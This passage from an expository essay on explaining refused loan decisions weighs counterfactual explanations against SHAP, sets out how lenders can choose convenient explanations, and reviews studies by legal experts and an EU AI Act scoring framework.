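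Counterfactuals also have a technical advantage over SHAP and Integrated Gradients because they directly describe the effect of a change, and anyone who can run the model can check that effect.

A decision usually has many counterfactuals, so someone has to define the smallest change. According to Barocas and colleagues, most researchers have followed Wachter and colleagues in dividing each feature's change by its typical spread in the data:

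$$\sum_j \frac{|x_j - x'_j|}{\mathrm{MAD}_j}$$

Here $x'$ is the altered input, and $\mathrm{MAD}_j$ is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the feature's values from their own median.

### Objections to counterfactual explanations

The refused applicant could have reached 30 points with €10,000 more income, €5,000 less debt or five more years of history. Suppose the median absolute deviations are €10,000 for income, €4,000 for debt and four years for history. The distances are then 1, 1.25 and 1.25, so the closest counterfactual changes her income. If the deviations were instead €8,000 for income and €5,000 for debt, the distances would be 1.25 for income and 1 for debt, and the closest counterfactual would change her debt. Only the debt counterfactual would lead her to the incorrect record. Which counterfactual she gets depends on how much other people's incomes and debts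 vary.

Barocas and colleagues object that this scale is unrelated to the money, effort or time a change would require of her, which differ from person to person. A lender could tailor its advice if it knew about her health, family and plans, but collecting that information would invade her privacy. They call this an autonomy paradox, because the lender would have to intrude on her life to respect her choices.

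People also usually cannot change one feature while everything else stays the same. If the applicant waits two years for a pay rise, her longer history adds four points and she needs only €6,000 more income. If she pays off €5,000 of debt and closes her only long-standing account, her history could fall to zero, leaving her with a score of 26. A counterfactual that changes a single feature would not show either result.

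Advice to raise or lower a feature can fail when doing so does not consistently improve the model's output. For instance, a lender's model might favour people with two to four years in their job over those with five or more, so an applicant who waits too long does worse. The lender may also have retrained its model by the time she applies again. Wachter and colleagues suggested treating a counterfactual as a promise that the lender must honour if she makes the change.

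These objections mostly concern counterfactuals used as advice. They do not make the statement about the original decision false. A more serious problem for anyone contesting a decision is that a counterfactual may highlight an easy change and hide a decisive factor that the person cannot change, such as race. Barocas and colleagues think principal reasons better reveal what counted against an applicant, since they can include factors she cannot change.

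Giving several counterfactuals would reduce the risk of omitting something important, but it could also reveal the model. In the example, the three single-feature changes give three points on the boundary between acceptance and refusal. That boundary is a plane, so anyone who knows the model is linear can work out the lender's rule for every applicant from them. Reconstructing a larger model takes more counterfactuals, but a lender that wants to protect its model still has an incentive to disclose few.

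*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes counterfactual explanations based on necessary reasons from those based on sufficient reasons, and finds that nearly all existing programs generate only one type of sufficient reason for individual decisions.

### When the explainer and the recipient have opposed interests

Engineers who debug their own model want its explanations to be as informative as possible. A lender that refuses a loan may prefer an explanation that gives the applicant no grounds for a challenge. Bordt and colleagues call the first situation cooperative and the second adversarial. They argue that explanation methods designed for cooperative situations are unsuitable for adversarial ones, because the lender controls the choices that determine the explanation.

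The lender can choose the explanation method, its settings, the reference data and the model itself. Bordt and colleagues use simple datasets to show how much freedom this gives the lender. They found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person in the German Credit data, which describe borrowers by 20 features. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even when the predictions matched. In another experiment, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one credit model also worked for a second, although both had made the same decision about the person.

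As a control, they also compared the SHAP explanations of a breast cancer classifier with 96% accuracy to those of the same classifier trained on random labels, and found the two hard to tell apart. The comparison used selected cases, so it does not establish how often people would confuse the two, but it suggests that an applicant could not judge a model's quality from such explanations.

A lender can exploit this freedom without making a false statement. In the example, it could choose the true counterfactual, out of the three, that was least likely to lead to a complaint. It could also compare her with all applicants so that debt came last in the SHAP list.

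Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that someone can also deliberately build a model that misleads both methods. Rawal and colleagues used this attack to test AXE.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated model has no unique true reason for a decision, and that its explanations are therefore to some degree impossible to contest. The first part is right if it means that several true explanations exist. But an explanation that names a feature the model ignored is still false, and an examiner with access to the model can show this. The Dun & Bradstreet case, for example, involved a dispute over whether an account matched the profiling at all. An explanation is harder to contest when it is true but the lender chose it over other true ones because it was convenient.

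### Limiting the lender's choices

A regulator could fix the explanation method, its settings and the reference group in advance. The US commentary does this only in part, because it leaves lenders a choice of two reference groups. If it allowed only one, the lender in the example could no longer decide whether credit history or debt came first. But the lender could still choose between equally accurate models that lead to different explanations. Bordt and colleagues doubt that an examiner could show that such a choice was inappropriate, even with access to the source code and training data.

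Bordt and colleagues would rather have an outside examiner test the decisions directly. An examiner who can submit cases to the model can measure how it treats different groups, using data she has chosen. She might also submit pairs of applications that differ in only one feature. Bordt and colleagues argue that the lender's explanations then become redundant, although they acknowledge that researchers have yet to establish which legal questions such tests can answer.

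This argument is convincing for discrimination, which often shows only across many decisions, but less convincing for an individual's complaint. An examiner could test the model in the example for weeks without discovering that the lender had recorded one woman's debt incorrectly. The woman needs to see her own data, so an explanation that lists it is not redundant.

Another possibility is to require several explanation methods. Fresz and colleagues note that agreement between methods can indicate correctness, but that there is no established way to resolve disagreements. Agreement is also weak evidence if the methods share a flaw, as LIME and SHAP do. *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) calls for standard metrics that resist manipulation, because evaluators can adjust a metric's settings until their preferred method does well.

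A legislator who wants to give lenders none of this discretion could require simple models that people can read directly. The example model is one, and publishing its rule would answer most questions about how it works. Bordt and colleagues expected such models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research that had tested this in adversarial settings.

### What legal experts thought of the explanations

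State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025), in *The explanation dialogues*, asked legal experts to judge explanations of refused loans under the GDPR. They approached about thirty people and obtained nine valid questionnaires and six follow-up interviews. The experts answered as if they were legal consultants to an imaginary bank that used a random forest with an accuracy of 81.5%.

Every expert saw a SHAP summary of the whole model and two of three explanations of the individual decision. The three were a SHAP list, counterfactuals generated by DiCE, and a pair of rules generated by LORE, one for the actual decision and one for a different outcome. Each expert judged the explanations for one customer the model had correctly classed as high-risk and one it had misclassified.

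Most experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. The SHAP summary did worst, mainly because it contained nothing about the particular customer. A small majority thought DiCE would help a customer contest the decision, but the experts considered it inadequate for checking whether the decision was lawful and fair. One expert thought such an explanation could please customers by telling them how to improve their chances, but could not see how it would help anyone assess discrimination. Opinions on LORE ranged from not at all helpful to very helpful, though only four experts saw it.

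State and colleagues could not say that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. The sample is too small to rank the methods, and each expert saw only some of them. The study appeared before the Court of Justice's ruling in C-203/22, so the experts could not apply the court's standard. Their complaints still match that standard fairly well, since the court also required an intelligible account of how the procedure applied to the person's own data.

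The experts' answers hardly changed when the prediction was wrong. This makes sense if the law entitles people to an explanation whatever the outcome, but it also means an explanation can be acceptable without helping anyone notice an error.

In the questionnaires, the experts raised no concerns about a conflict of interest between the bank and its customers, although some did in the interviews. The lack of concerns in the questionnaires is weak evidence against Bordt and colleagues' argument, because the experts were answering on the bank's behalf and the scenario assumed that the bank gave its explanations voluntarily and truthfully.

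### Scoring methods against the AI Act

In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (April 2026), Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul tried to quantify the Act's requirements. They rated ten explanation methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties. A legal expert among the three decided which properties each provision requires, and a formula combined the ratings into a score between 0 and 1.

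For Article 86, the formula averages three parts. Faithfulness combines the marks for "no false positives" (the explanation includes only features that influence the output) and "no false negatives" (it leaves out only irrelevant ones). Robustness combines stability with resistance to manipulation, which counts half as much. The third part is sparsity, or how few features the explanation contains. After dividing each mark by 5, the score for SHAP is

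$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{1 + 1}{2} + \frac{0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.8}{1.5} + 0.6\right) = 0.80$$

The same calculation gives these results for SHAP and five other methods. Anchors produces short if-then rules, RuleSHAP combines rules with SHAP, and CEM looks for the smallest set of features whose presence or absence determines the output.

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Sparsity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
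| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| CEM | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The published top three for Article 86 are SHAP, Anchors and RuleSHAP. But CEM and DiCE scored the same as RuleSHAP, which Sovrano had introduced in an earlier paper.

The marks are judgements rather than measurements, drafted by ChatGPT 4o and then all changed by the researchers after they consulted the literature. The researchers say the marks are meaningful only for comparing these ten methods, and warn that they do not prove legal compliance.

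SHAP's perfect score for faithfulness is hard to defend. When the reference group is the applicants who narrowly passed, SHAP gives the refused applicant's credit history a score of zero, although five more years would have got her the loan. By the definition above, this is a false negative. SHAP can also give a negative score to a feature that made no difference to the decision, as with the high-income applicant's debt in an earlier example. The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues applies to exact SHAP values, so poor approximation is not the only cause of such failures.

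Sovrano and colleagues base the perfect marks partly on the axioms that exact SHAP values satisfy, but those axioms do not rule out the failures just described. Their paper cites neither the theorem nor the attack by Slack and colleagues, and it gives SHAP 4 out of 5 for resistance to manipulation.

SHAP received only 3 for covering the model's full rationale, but this does not affect its faithfulness score because the researchers decided that Article 86 does not require this property. If the property counted equally with the other two, the score would be 0.87.

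These marks largely determine the ranking. If SHAP had received 3 instead of 5 for both kinds of error, its overall score for Article 86 would be 0.67, slightly below that of Anchors. Sovrano and colleagues checked that the rankings held when the legal weights changed by up to 0.2, but they did not vary the marks in this test.

The framework is more useful as a checklist, because lawyers and engineers who use it must state which properties they think each provision requires. But it covers only part of what Article 86 requires. The refused applicant can ask what role the system played in the decision, and even a faithful SHAP list would not show that an officer could overrule the system.
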